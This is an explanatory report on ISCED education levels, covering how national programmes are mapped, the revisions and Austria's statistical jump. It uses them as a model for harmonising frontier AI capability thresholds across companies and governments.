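# ISCED as a model for shared AI capability thresholds

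## What are ISCED levels and AI capability thresholds for?

The International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED) is a common scale of education levels. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, developed it in the mid-1970s so that countries could report on their schools and universities in terms other countries could understand. Each country keeps its own school system and terminology, and a separate table assigns every national programme to one of nine levels, numbered 0 to 8.

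AI capability thresholds are much newer than ISCED. An AI company describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Some governments set thresholds too, usually based on the amount of computing used to train a model. Companies and governments define these thresholds separately and check them in different ways, so outsiders can rarely tell whether models that have crossed different thresholds are alike in any way that matters. Education statistics had a similar problem before ISCED existed.

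### Why school names do not add up

Suppose a statistician wants to know whether Denmark or Germany has more children in primary school. The Danish *folkeskole* combines primary and lower secondary school, and Statistics Denmark's *Primary and lower secondary education* counts its pupils together across eleven year groups, from preschool class to 10th form. The German *Grundschule* normally has four year groups, for children aged 6 to 10, although WENR, a reference site on national education systems, notes that six-year versions exist. If both countries had the same number of children in every year group, and all of them stayed to the last form, the Danish total would still be 2.75 times the German one, solely because the two countries divide schooling differently.

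School names make education systems even harder to compare, because the same word can refer to different levels in different countries. A German child can enter a *Gymnasium* at about ten, straight from primary school (*Grundschule*), while a Danish *gymnasium* takes teenagers who have finished primary and lower secondary school (*folkeskole*). A French *collège* teaches children from about 11, while an American college awards bachelor's degrees. *Hochschule* literally translates as "high school" but means an institution of higher education. Eurydice's *The structure of the European education systems 2023/2024* (2023), a set of diagrams from the European Union's education information network, covers 39 education systems in 37 countries, including three in Belgium.

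Translating the terms would not solve this, because the systems differ in structure as well as vocabulary. Eurydice sorts European primary and lower secondary schooling into three models, and no term for "primary school" covers the same ages in all three. In some countries, all pupils follow a common curriculum in a single structure until compulsory education ends. In others, they finish primary school and then move together to a lower secondary stage with a shared core curriculum. In the rest, they split after primary school into separate tracks that lead to different certificates.

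Statisticians handle this kind of problem with a statistical classification. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) define one as a set of discrete categories that are exhaustive (every item has a category) and mutually exclusive (no item fits two categories at the same level). The guidelines also require statistical feasibility, which means that people can tell the categories apart accurately and consistently from information they can get, such as answers on a form. Each international classification has a custodian responsible for developing and maintaining it, which for ISCED is UNESCO.

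International classifications are deliberate simplifications, meant to make figures from different countries "reasonably comparable", in the words of the UN Statistics Division, and to give countries a basis for their own classifications.

ISCED has had two major revisions, in 1997 and 2011. The current version has nine levels, up from seven in the 1997 version, mainly because it divides higher education more finely. The names below follow Eurostat's *International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED)* (2023), a guide from the EU's statistical office.

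| ISCED level | Name | What programmes at this level typically do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early childhood education | Introduce young children to organised instruction outside the family |
| 1 | Primary education | Teach basic reading, writing and mathematics |
| 2 | Lower secondary education | Build on primary education; pupils usually enter between ages 10 and 13 |
| 3 | Upper secondary education | Complete secondary education; pupils usually enter between ages 14 and 16 |
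| 4 | Post-secondary non-tertiary education | Prepare people who have finished level 3 for work or for higher education |
| 5 | Short-cycle tertiary education | Give practical training for particular occupations |
| 6 | Bachelor's or equivalent level | Lead to a first degree |
| 7 | Master's or equivalent level | Lead to a second degree, or to a long first degree of the same standing |
| 8 | Doctoral or equivalent level | Lead to an advanced research degree |

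A country's ISCED mapping is a table that connects its own programmes and qualifications to these levels. UNESCO, Eurostat and the OECD draw up the mappings with national statisticians, and consult a country when a programme is hard to place. OECD (2015) calls a common framework like this a prerequisite for internationally comparable education statistics. The mappings allow the Danish school to remain a single school in Danish law while its younger pupils count towards level 1 and its older ones towards level 2.

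Totals across borders then become possible. Eurostat's *Primary education statistics* (2023) put the number of primary pupils in the EU in 2021 at 23.2 million, with an average of 13.4 pupils per teacher and a range from 8.0 in Greece to 18.7 in Romania. Without an agreed idea of what counts as primary, nobody could say whether the Greek and Romanian figures described the same thing. (The features that decide a programme's level, such as its entry requirements and its length, are the subject of the next section.)

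### Frontier models and what goes into them

The AI thresholds discussed here apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a UK government definition, under which a frontier model can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds "the most advanced models". An earlier version said "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the standard rises as models improve. The paper's examples from mid-2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now. Laws define the group in other ways.

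A developer makes such a model by training it, which means computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP here measures total operations, not operations per second. AI law frequently refers to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A cluster of machines performing a billion billion operations every second would take about 116 days to reach that total.

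Most leading developers have also published a safety framework, a set of rules that links what their models can do to tests and safeguards. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists the contents as thresholds, safety evaluations and mitigation strategies, all specified before the company develops the model they apply to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have since begun to make parts of that commitment law.

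Much of a threshold's value comes from setting it early. A company that has spent heavily on a new model has a strong incentive to judge its test results acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this point about limits on risk, and it also applies to limits on capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that some safeguards take a long time to build, so a company that waits for a dangerous ability to appear before deciding how to respond may be too late.

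### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a line set by the number of operations used to train a model. The standard example is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Compute is easy to measure and can be forecast before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from less compute, so a harmful model can fall below the threshold and a harmless one above it. Both Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

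A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a system that gives clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Checking for this ability requires testing the model, which is slower and less certain than counting training operations but measures what people worry about much more directly. Capability thresholds are now the most common kind in company frameworks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of the twelve published policies it compared in 2025.

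A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators have used such thresholds for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a rule under which a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They leave both numbers blank, and setting them is hard. AI developers have little of the long accident record or understanding of failure modes that exists in aviation, and AI has no single use for which accidents could be counted. When experts discussed this problem at the AI Action Summit, some replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

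A model can cross one of the three thresholds, for compute, capability or risk, without crossing the others. An imaginary model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be over the European compute threshold before anyone tested it. Testers might then find that it can or cannot give usable help with a pathogen. If it can, the chance of an outbreak still depends on who gets access to the model, how many of them want to do harm, whether they have a laboratory, and how well public health services are prepared. Compute is therefore a rough proxy for capability, and capability is a somewhat better proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to choose the capabilities that should trigger safeguards. They would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, since those are the ones a company can test with some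 confidence.

The vocabulary is not settled. A post on the OECD's AI site about the summit discussions, which has the same main title as that paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns that these terms have no universally accepted definitions. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for lines that describe what a model can do, which this report calls capability thresholds. As with *gymnasium*, the same term can mean different things depending on who uses it.

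### Why anyone wants comparable thresholds

A primary school serves children who live nearby, but an AI company can offer one model to customers in many countries at once. People in all of those countries are exposed to whatever the model can do, wherever the company tested it and whichever rules it followed. To judge how dangerous a foreign model is, a government has to interpret a threshold that someone else set.

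AI companies' capability thresholds are currently difficult to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often check them with internal tests that outsiders cannot inspect. The same model can cross one company's threshold for cyberattacks without crossing another's, so a reader learns little from hearing that two developers each "stayed below the threshold."

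Competition is the larger worry. If two companies' models improve at the same pace, but one adds costly safeguards at an early sign of danger and the other waits for a later one, the second can release sooner or to more people. Both can truthfully say that they follow a safety framework. Customers and investors can see that the second company is faster but not that it is less cautious, so the stricter company comes under pressure to raise its threshold. Anterola and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. They discuss companies, but a similar pressure plausibly acts on governments that fear driving AI development to a country where duties begin later.

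This argument rests on incentives, and it is hard to say how strong they are in practice. The companies' own statements are consistent with it. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its measures protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", which is roughly the danger a release adds to what is already available. By that measure, a lax competitor that releases a dangerous ability adds danger itself and also makes the next company's release of the same ability appear to add less. Such statements support the case for common thresholds, but a company can also use them as an excuse to relax its own.

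Some of the demand for common practice comes from industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) suggests that harmonised approaches may help with the unsolved problem of choosing a baseline against which to judge a model. Participants in the summit discussions, however, warned against groupthink and against holding every kind of danger to one standard when the evidence differs so much. Cybercrime is an established problem with a record to study, while AI systems acting on their own are a newer concern. But thresholds can be comparable without being identical. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with each company free to be stricter.

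### The question

ISCED lets countries with different schools, laws and terminology report against one set of education levels while keeping their own systems. It is an open question whether companies and governments could likewise keep their own AI thresholds and still place models on shared levels, using a method that outsiders can follow and check.

ISCED classifies education programmes and the qualifications they lead to, using features a ministry can look up. It does not measure what pupils have learned. A shared AI scale would classify models by their abilities, which somebody would first have to test.

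ISCED levels and AI thresholds also differ in purpose. Assigning a course to ISCED level 4 instead of level 5 changes a figure in a statistical table. When a model reaches an AI threshold, its developer may have to strengthen security, restrict access or hold back a release. A model placed one level too low could therefore reach the public without safeguards it needs, and one placed a level too high could delay its developer by months. The developer usually runs the tests that determine the level. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that existing thresholds mostly concern what developers must do as capability rises, and largely leave open who may then have access to it.

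## How does ISCED place national programmes at common levels?

To give a German apprenticeship or a Chilean primary school an ISCED level, a statistician looks at who can enter the programme, how many years of schooling they already have, how long the programme lasts, and what its graduates may study next. The statistician does not read the textbooks or test the pupils. The answers lead to a three-digit code whose first digit is the level. The rules come from the ISCED 2011 text, which UNESCO's General Conference adopted in November 2011. The OECD's *ISCED 2011 Operational Manual*, a joint work with UNESCO and Eurostat, is part of the later guidance for national statisticians and adds examples of programmes countries have already classified.

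### The programme as the unit

ISCED's basic unit is the programme. The OECD's *Definition and classification of educational programmes* (2017), a chapter of a handbook for education statisticians, defines a programme as a collection of educational activities with a predetermined objective or a specified set of tasks to complete. The activities can include lessons, work experience in a firm, a research project or a dissertation. A programme can therefore be a single subject studied for one certificate, or many years of general schooling.

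ISCED classifies programmes rather than schools, which removes much of the trouble with school names. A German *Gymnasium* runs a lower secondary programme and an upper secondary programme, each with its own level, so nobody has to assign a single level to the whole school.

The 2011 version has parallel codes for programmes and for educational attainment, meaning the highest qualification a person holds. Enrolment figures use the programme codes, and figures on how educated a population is use the attainment codes. The two usually match. According to Eurostat, the exceptions are mainly short programmes, whose graduates count one level lower. Estonia, for instance, has vocational courses that follow basic education and can last from six months to three and a half years. A person whose highest qualification comes from one of these courses counts at level 2.

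### Proxies for content

An ISCED level represents how complex and specialised a programme's content is. The OECD considers curricula "too diverse, multi-faceted and complex" for anyone to compare them directly and judge clearly that one belongs to a higher level than another. For example, if one country teaches algebra early and foreign languages late, and another does the opposite, there is no agreed way to weigh a year of algebra against a year of French.

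ISCED therefore relies on proxy criteria, observable features that tend to accompany more advanced content, much as training compute is used as a proxy for an AI model's abilities. A programme that admits only people who have finished lower secondary school, and ends twelve years after they started primary school, probably teaches more advanced material than one that admits ten-year-olds. A ministry can check both facts without assessing what the programme teaches.

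Some of these proxies are main criteria, which a programme must meet to belong at a level. Others are subsidiary criteria, which many but not all programmes at the level meet. The table shows the OECD's list of criteria for levels 2, 3 and 4, with the usual durations.

| ISCED level | Main criteria | Subsidiary criteria | Usual length | Total years since the start of level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
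| 2: Lower secondary | Teaching becomes more subject-oriented; entry requirements (completion of level 1); total years since the start of level 1 | Typical entry age; subject teachers and their qualifications; part of compulsory education | 2 to 5 years, most often 3 | 8 to 11 at the end of the level, most often 9 |
| 3: Upper secondary | Final stage of general or vocational secondary education; entry requirements (completion of level 2); total years since the start of level 1 | More varied programmes, with more options and streams; teachers' qualifications | 2 to 5 years, most often 3 | 11 to 13 at the end of the level, most often 12 |
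| 4: Post-secondary non-tertiary | General or vocational orientation; content more complex than level 3 and less complex than tertiary education; entry requirements (completion of level 3) | None | 6 months to 2 or 3 years | No set figure |

Entry to level 4 presupposes level 3, which presupposes level 2, which presupposes level 1. Total duration is also counted from the start of level 1, so an error about where primary school begins or ends would carry into the levels above. Primary education therefore needs a firmer starting point of its own, which its main criteria provide: systematic teaching of fundamental skills such as reading, writing and mathematics, a typical entry age and duration, and usually one main teacher for each class.

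Level 4 fits the method less well because one of its main criteria is the complexity of the content, which proxies are supposed to save statisticians from comparing. The OECD also notes that level 4 programmes are often not significantly more advanced than level 3 programmes, because they tend to broaden knowledge instead of deepening it. In practice, the two levels probably differ mainly in their entry requirements, and some of the German codes below support this.

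### Fixed criteria and free ages?

ISCED's criteria are not quite the same everywhere, and countries do not entirely choose their own ages.

Many of the criteria are ranges. The ISCED 2011 text allows four to seven years for primary education, with six the most common length, and two to five years for lower secondary. The OECD's handbook allows slightly wider ranges of four to eight years for primary and two to six for lower secondary. An official primary stage of eight years would fit the handbook's range but not the original text's.

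Within those ranges, the boundary between two levels usually follows the country's transition point. Most German children leave primary school after year 4, so year 5 counts as lower secondary education. In a country with a six-year primary school, children in year 5 are still at level 1, though they could be the same age as the German children and learning much the same mathematics. ISCED allows this difference because a change of school or teaching style is a real feature of an education system, and because ministries already collect their figures by stage.

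ISCED also constrains ages to some extent. At level 0, the age group a programme is meant for is a main criterion. It also divides the level into educational programmes for children under three and pre-primary education, which runs from three until school starts. These programmes must also offer the equivalent of at least two hours of educational activities a day on 100 days a year, which helps to separate early education from childcare. At level 1, a main criterion is the typical entry age, which under ISCED 2011 should be from five to seven.

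Age matters less at higher levels. It is only a subsidiary criterion at level 2 and is not listed as a criterion at level 3. German evening schools that offer adults a lower secondary certificate have the same code as daytime schools for teenagers.

Countries also have some discretion over other features. ISCED separates general from vocational education at levels 2 to 5, but at levels 6 to 8 it has no detailed international definitions of "academic" and "professional", so countries may use their own. Vocational programmes are either school-based or combine school with work. The 2016 manual for the joint data collection of UNESCO, the OECD and Eurostat separates the two types at 75 per cent of the curriculum taught in school or by distance learning. It describes this figure as a general guideline that countries may need to apply differently.

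The official wording became more modest over time. UNESCO's *ISCED 1997* described the basic concept and definitions as "universally valid and invariant to the particular circumstances" of any national system. The OECD describes the 2011 version as "intended to be internationally valid".

### An eight-year primary school

Some programmes cover more than one level. Chile's *educación básica*, for example, combines primary and lower secondary schooling in eight years, according to the country's education quality agency, Agencia de Calidad de la Educación. Students then take four years of *educación media*, which correspond to upper secondary education.

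For a school like this, a statistician first looks for an official division into stages. If there is one and it fits the usual durations, the statistician puts the level boundary there. If the eight years are undivided, the ISCED rule is to count the first six at level 1, because primary education most often lasts six years, and the remaining two at level 2. Level 2 then ends after eight years of schooling and level 3 after twelve, which fits the normal pattern.

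With 100 pupils in each year group, the school would report 600 pupils in primary education and 200 in lower secondary education. A count based on the school's name would put all 800 in primary education. The classification doesn't change the school itself, and pupils may not notice when they move from level 1 to level 2 between school years.

The split is harder to apply to teachers because one person may teach at both levels. If a country cannot assign teachers to a level directly, the joint manual recommends dividing them in proportion to their working hours. A teacher who spends 18 of 24 weekly hours with the first six year groups would count as three-quarters of a teacher at level 1 and one-quarter at level 2. If a country split the pupils but left all the teachers in primary education, figures such as the number of pupils per teacher would be wrong.

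### Completion, access and the three digits

A student can finish a programme without completing its ISCED level. For example, a one-year course may end with an examination and a certificate but cover only a fraction of what the level normally involves. ISCED therefore records whether a programme completes its level and whether it gives access to a higher one.

At level 1 and at levels 4 to 8, a programme completes the level if it meets the requirements for content and minimum duration. At levels 2 and 3, any programme that gives access to a higher level completes its own. A final programme that doesn't give such access can also complete the level if it lasts at least two years and ends at least eight years after the start of primary school for level 2, or eleven years for level 3. ISCED classes programmes that meet those minimum durations but are only one part of the level as partial completion.

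The three-digit code puts these decisions together. The first digit is the level. At most levels, the second is 4 for general or academic programmes and 5 for vocational or professional ones. At levels 2 and 3, the third digit has these meanings:

- 1: the programme does not complete the level
- 2: it partially completes the level
- 3: it completes the level but does not give direct access to a higher one
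- 4: it completes the level and gives direct access to a higher one

An imaginary three-year course for electricians is open to pupils who have finished nine years of school. It requires completion of level 2 and ends after twelve years of schooling, so its first digit is 3. It leads to a qualification for a particular occupation, so its second digit is 5. The third digit depends on what graduates may do next. If they can enter a tertiary programme at level 5, 6 or 7 directly, the code is 354. If they can go on only to a level 4 course, the code is 353, because level 4 does not count as a "higher level" for this purpose.

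Shorter versions of the course would have other codes. A first year that only counts towards later training would be 351. Two years that form the first part of a longer upper secondary sequence, without access to tertiary education, could be 352. All four codes begin with a 3, so a table that shows only levels would put all these students in upper secondary education.

Access depends on national rules as well as on teaching. If the government later opened its technical colleges to the electricians, their course would move from 353 to 354 even if the lessons stayed the same. The third digit is therefore good evidence of where a qualification can lead, but weaker evidence of what its holders have learned.

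Tertiary programmes use further values for the third digit. At levels 6 and 7, these show where a degree comes in the national sequence, such as whether it is a first degree or follows an earlier one. A master's programme that follows a bachelor's degree usually takes one to four years. A long first degree that students enter straight from secondary school can also reach level 7, but normally takes five to seven years.

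### A real mapping: Germany

A country's full ISCED mapping, as Eurostat describes it, gives each programme's main characteristics as well as its codes in both the 1997 and 2011 versions. Countries update their mappings every year through a questionnaire. A shorter one appears in Germany's national education report, as Bildung in Deutschland's *Zuordnung nationaler Bildungsgänge und -einrichtungen zur ISCED 1997 und ISCED 2011* (2026). These are some of its entries:

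| German programme | Approximate meaning | ISCED code | Common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grundschule*, years 1 to 4 | Primary school | 100 | Primary |
| *Orientierungsstufe*, years 5 and 6 | Orientation stage before pupils settle in a track | 241 | Lower secondary |
| *Gymnasium*, years 5 to 9 or 10 | Academic secondary school, lower years | 244 | Lower secondary |
| *Gymnasium*, *Oberstufe* | Academic secondary school, upper years | 344 | Upper secondary |
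| *Berufsschule*, first training | Vocational school for apprentices | 354 | Upper secondary |
| *Berufsschule*, second training after a university entrance qualification | Vocational school for apprentices who could already enter university | 454 | Post-secondary non-tertiary |
| *Meister* training, under 880 hours | Short course for master craftspeople | 554 | Short-cycle tertiary |
| *Meister* training, 880 hours or more | Longer course for master craftspeople | 655 | Bachelor's or equivalent |
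| *Diplom* from a *Fachhochschule* | Degree from a university of applied sciences | 645 | Bachelor's or equivalent |
| *Diplom* from a university | Long first degree | 746 | Master's or equivalent |

Some German qualifications have a single name but appear at two ISCED levels. The level of a *Diplom* depends on the kind of institution that awards it. For *Meister* training, the dividing line is 880 hours of preparatory courses.

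The *Gymnasium* shows how closely the codes follow national transitions. It takes eight years in some German schools and nine in others. In the eight-year version, the three-year upper stage starts after year 9, so year 10 is at level 3. In the nine-year version, year 10 is still part of level 2. Two pupils in their tenth year of school can therefore be counted at different levels.

The *Berufsschule* is harder to reconcile with the idea that levels represent content. Two apprentices training for the same job can attend the same lessons, and could take the same final examination, but be placed at different levels. One who came from lower secondary school counts at level 3, while one who already has a university entrance qualification counts at level 4, under a definition that the German mapping attributes to Eurostat. The codes make sense as a record of how much education each apprentice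 has had in total, but not as a judgement that one is learning more complex material.

A similar rule applies to the *Fachoberschule*, a school that prepares students for higher education. Its two-year course, for students without earlier vocational training, is coded 344. Its one-year course is coded 444, a higher level, because its students have already completed such training.

Some entries do not follow obviously from the general rules. The German mapping gives certain one-year courses for health and social care the code 353, which means they complete level 3 but do not give access to a higher level. The joint manual normally requires programmes with this code to last at least two years. There may be a good reason for the exception, but the code does not show it. Other statisticians need to see the programme's entry requirements and length beside the code to judge whether they would have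 made the same choice.

A few pupils do not fit any level. Germany uses the code 999 for some pupils at special schools, mostly with intellectual disabilities, whom it cannot assign to a stage of education. The same code covers programmes in the state of Hesse that serve refugees and asylum seekers but do not correspond to a type of school. This leftover category lets the figures include everyone without statisticians having to guess a level.

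### Levels describe programmes, not people's abilities

According to paragraph 24 of ISCED 2011, a level describes the learning that a programme aims to provide. It does not assess the competencies of individuals, because there is no close and universal relationship between the programme a person has completed and what that person can do. At best, the level gives a first approximation of the knowledge and skills of someone who has just finished the programme.

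Two people who both finished general upper secondary school (code 344) have the same ISCED attainment level, though one can read difficult texts with ease and the other struggles with a newspaper article. They would still have that level thirty years later, whatever they had learned or forgotten since. A programmer who left school after level 2 and learned entirely from books and practice stays at level 2 until they earn a recognised higher-level qualification.

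ISCED reflects learning indirectly, because students usually have to pass an assessment to complete a programme, and completion determines their attainment level. But each country or school sets its own assessments, and the classification process does not include a check on whether a pass in one country would be a pass in another. If a ministry made its final school examination much easier but left the entry requirements, duration and access rights alone, more people would reach level 3 and the programme would keep its code. It would take a separate test to find out whether those people read or calculate as well as earlier graduates.

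## Have ISCED levels stayed comparable across countries and revisions?

UNESCO has revised ISCED twice since the 1970s, and a revision can move a programme to another level even if its lessons and examinations stay the same. When European surveys switched to the latest version, the share of Austrian women in their early thirties with a tertiary qualification rose by almost 14 percentage points in one year because statisticians had moved one type of qualification up a level. Most of these women had finished studying long before the switch.

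Few countries had a jump like Austria's, and the levels for school education have kept the same numbers since the first version. It is harder to tell whether a level means the same thing in two countries.

### Three versions of the scale

UNESCO designed ISCED in the early 1970s. An international education conference in Geneva approved it in 1975, and UNESCO's member states endorsed it at the General Conference in 1978. This version, known as ISCED 1976, had levels 0 to 7 but no level 4, and used code 9 for programmes that did not fit any level.

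The next version came in 1997. The preface to UNESCO's *International Standard Classification of Education* (1997) cites many new forms of vocational training, more kinds of provider and the growth of distance education. Two decades of use had also shown that the rules for choosing a level needed tightening. The new version used the vacant level 4 for courses between secondary and tertiary education. It also put almost all higher education below the doctorate into level 5, so a two-year technical course and a master's degree now had the same number. A letter separated some of these programmes. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes 5A as more theory-based and 5B as more practical and tied to particular occupations.

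The broad level 5 became less useful after 1999, when European governments began to adopt separate bachelor's and master's degrees under an agreement called the Bologna Process. The 2011 version split the old level 5 into levels 5, 6 and 7 and moved doctorates from level 6 to level 8, increasing the number of levels from seven to nine. It also extended level 0 to programmes for children under three.

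| Type of education | ISCED 1976 | ISCED 1997 | ISCED 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes for children under three | No level | No level | 0 |
| Pre-primary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Primary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower secondary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper secondary | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Between secondary and tertiary | No separate level | 4 | 4 |
| Short tertiary courses | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First degrees | 6 | 5 | 6 (7 for long degrees) |
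| Master's degrees | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Doctorates | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Across successive versions of ISCED, level 6 has meant a first degree, then a doctorate, then a first degree again. Anyone using old tables needs to know which version the statisticians followed.

UNESCO also changed how it tries to keep countries consistent. In 1997 it treated the operational manual and the process of applying it as an essential part of ISCED. It argued that without detailed instructions, no country could tell whether it assigned programmes the same way others did. In the 2011 draft of UNESCO's *International Standard Classification of Education*, the mappings have that role, alongside the definitions and codes. Countries still have a manual, but the mappings also let outsiders see how each country used it to classify its programmes.

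### Linking old figures to new ones

A correspondence table shows where the contents of each old category belong in a new version. This is simple for most of the scale. For example, old level 1 becomes new level 1, and old level 6 becomes new level 8.

Old level 5 is harder to compare across versions because its programmes now belong to three levels. A country that reported 100,000 students at level 5 under the 1997 version might report 20,000 at level 5, 50,000 at level 6 and 30,000 at level 7 under the 2011 version. The new figures add up to the old total, but to work them out from that total, a statistician also needs enrolment figures for each programme and a mapping that gives the programme's code in both versions.

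Eurostat avoids much of this difficulty by using broader groups. In Eurostat's *Implementation of ISCED 2011* (2017), "low" education covers levels 0 to 2 and "medium" covers levels 3 and 4 in both versions. "High" covers levels 5 and 6 in the 1997 version and levels 5 to 8 in the 2011 version. With these groups, figures on people's highest qualifications remained comparable over time in every country with data except Austria and Estonia.

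That is a good record for a major revision, but the individual levels may have been less stable, since a qualification can move between levels 5, 6 and 7 and stay in the "high" group.

### Austria's jump

Austria's higher technical and vocational colleges take pupils at about 14 and teach them for five years. Under the 1997 version of ISCED, Austria reported their final qualification at level 4, with a note that it was equivalent to tertiary education. Under the 2011 version, the programme spans more than one level and its final qualification is classified at level 5. In Eurostat's groups, the colleges' graduates went from "medium" to "high".

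The effect appeared in 2014, when the EU's Labour Force Survey began using the 2011 version. DBnomics, a website that republishes official statistics, has the Eurostat figures for women aged 30 to 34:

| Year | Austrian women aged 30–34 with tertiary education |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 23.9% |
| 2012 | 26.5% |
| 2013 | 27.8% |
| 2014 | 41.6% |
| 2015 | 40.0% |

Between 2009 and 2013 the share grew by about one percentage point a year. If it had kept growing at that rate in 2014, the reclassification would account for nearly 13 points of that year's 13.8-point rise. The OECD (2023) later reported that 15 per cent of Austrians aged 25 to 34 had a level 5 vocational qualification as their highest, which makes this estimate plausible.

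The change affected how Austria compared with other EU countries. The EU was aiming for at least 40 per cent of people aged 30 to 34 to have tertiary qualifications. Cedefop's *On the way to 2020* (2015), which still used the older figures, put Austria at 27.3 per cent and the EU average at 36.8 per cent. This was the only indicator discussed in Cedefop's summary on which Austria compared unfavourably with the EU. Reclassification then raised the share among Austrian women above 40 per cent in a single year.

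The new figure may be right. Austria had already marked the qualification as equivalent to tertiary education, so the old figure arguably understated how educated Austrians were. But the country's statistical office, Statistics Austria, still groups these graduates differently. Its *Educational attainment* puts level 5 with upper secondary education in a group covering levels 3 to 5, which contained 63.2 per cent of residents aged 15 and over in 2023. The separate group for levels 6 to 8 contained 19.1 per cent. A technical college graduate with the same ISCED code in both systems can therefore be in Eurostat's top group and Austria's middle one.

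Estonia's figures moved the other way. Graduates of its vocational courses after basic education counted at level 3 under the 1997 version and now count at level 2, so they went from "medium" to "low" although their education had not changed.

Eurostat marks such changes with the letter "b", for a break in the series. The letter shows that the method changed, but not how much this affected the figures. The Austrian series has another break in 2021, when the women's share fell only slightly, from 45.4 to 45.1 per cent. Someone who copied the numbers without the letters could easily mistake the 2014 jump for a sudden expansion of Austrian higher education.

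### Who keeps the levels consistent

The UNESCO Institute for Statistics maintains ISCED and advises countries on how to use it, while UNESCO's General Conference adopts new versions. The institute collects education data jointly with the OECD and Eurostat from participating countries, mostly members of the OECD or the EU. These countries can answer one set of questionnaires instead of three, and all three organisations have a reason to query a doubtful code. The institute surveys other countries on its own, so their mappings to ISCED levels probably face fewer outside checks.

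Outside checks matter because the people who know a national programme best usually work for the government whose figures depend on the level it is given. There is no sign that Austria moved its colleges to reach the EU target, but the case shows how much a country's figures can depend on one code. The plans for ISCED 2011 included peer review of a country's mapping by experts from outside that country.

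The 2011 manual also provided for a permanent committee, in a paragraph quoted in Labe's *Update on the revision of the International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED)*. The committee would advise the UNESCO Institute for Statistics on classifying national programmes and identify parts of ISCED that needed work. Its members would include education and statistics experts from different regions, as well as researchers who use the data. UNESCO did not expect the committee to revise ISCED itself.

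A panel that the institute set up in June 2023 carried out the latest review. Brazil, Cameroon, Egypt, India, Jamaica and Norway had seats, as did international bodies such as the OECD, the International Labour Organization and Education International, a federation of teachers' unions. The chair came from the UN's committee of classification experts.

The panel considered 16 issues. For each, it could propose a change, ask for more information or leave ISCED as it was. By Labe's count, nine issues concerned definitions or scope, at least in part. The other seven concerned only implementation and guidance, which suggests that much of the trouble comes from how countries apply the rules.

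The panel finished in September 2024. For the UN Statistical Commission's meeting in March 2025, the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Report of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization Institute* (2024) announced that the institute was considering a draft of the recommendations and had set up new ways to track and validate changes in ISCED over time. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2024), written for the same meeting, listed the challenges before the panel. After almost 50 years of ISCED, the first challenge was still its central task of making sure that countries and regions classify education programmes consistently at the same level.

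UNESCO's General Conference adopted the recommendations in November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2025). The revision is due to continue until 2027, when the General Conference should vote on the results. UNESCO plans to amend the 2011 levels and to comprehensively revise only its separate classification of fields of study, so the nine levels will probably remain.

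UNESCO's *Consultancy*, a recruitment notice, describes four task forces that will prepare the changes. They cover early childhood education, the difference between academic and professional programmes at levels 6 to 8, work-based learning, and fields of study. None focuses mainly on cross-country consistency, although clearer definitions in those areas should help. The institute may also be able to improve consistency without changing the standard, through guidance and checks on mappings.

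This process gives governments a say and time to adapt, but it is slow. The planned vote will come four years after the start of the review. European labour force data switched to the 2011 version three years after its adoption, and a similar delay this time would mean new figures in about 2030.

### Schneider's tests

Countries can follow the same ISCED manual and still produce categories that mean different things. Silke Schneider, a social scientist at the German research institute GESIS, has studied this problem since the 2000s, mainly using the 1997 version.

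*The International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED-97)* (2008), edited by Schneider, evaluates the classification in 15 European countries. The contributors checked whether official codes followed the definitions, whether they grouped similar qualifications together, and whether the resulting categories were related to outcomes that education normally influences, such as the jobs people get. They found that countries had interpreted the rules differently. In the United Kingdom, for instance, official statistics counted good GCSE results as a form of upper secondary attainment, although pupils usually take GCSEs at 16, when many pupils elsewhere in Europe have only just finished lower secondary school.

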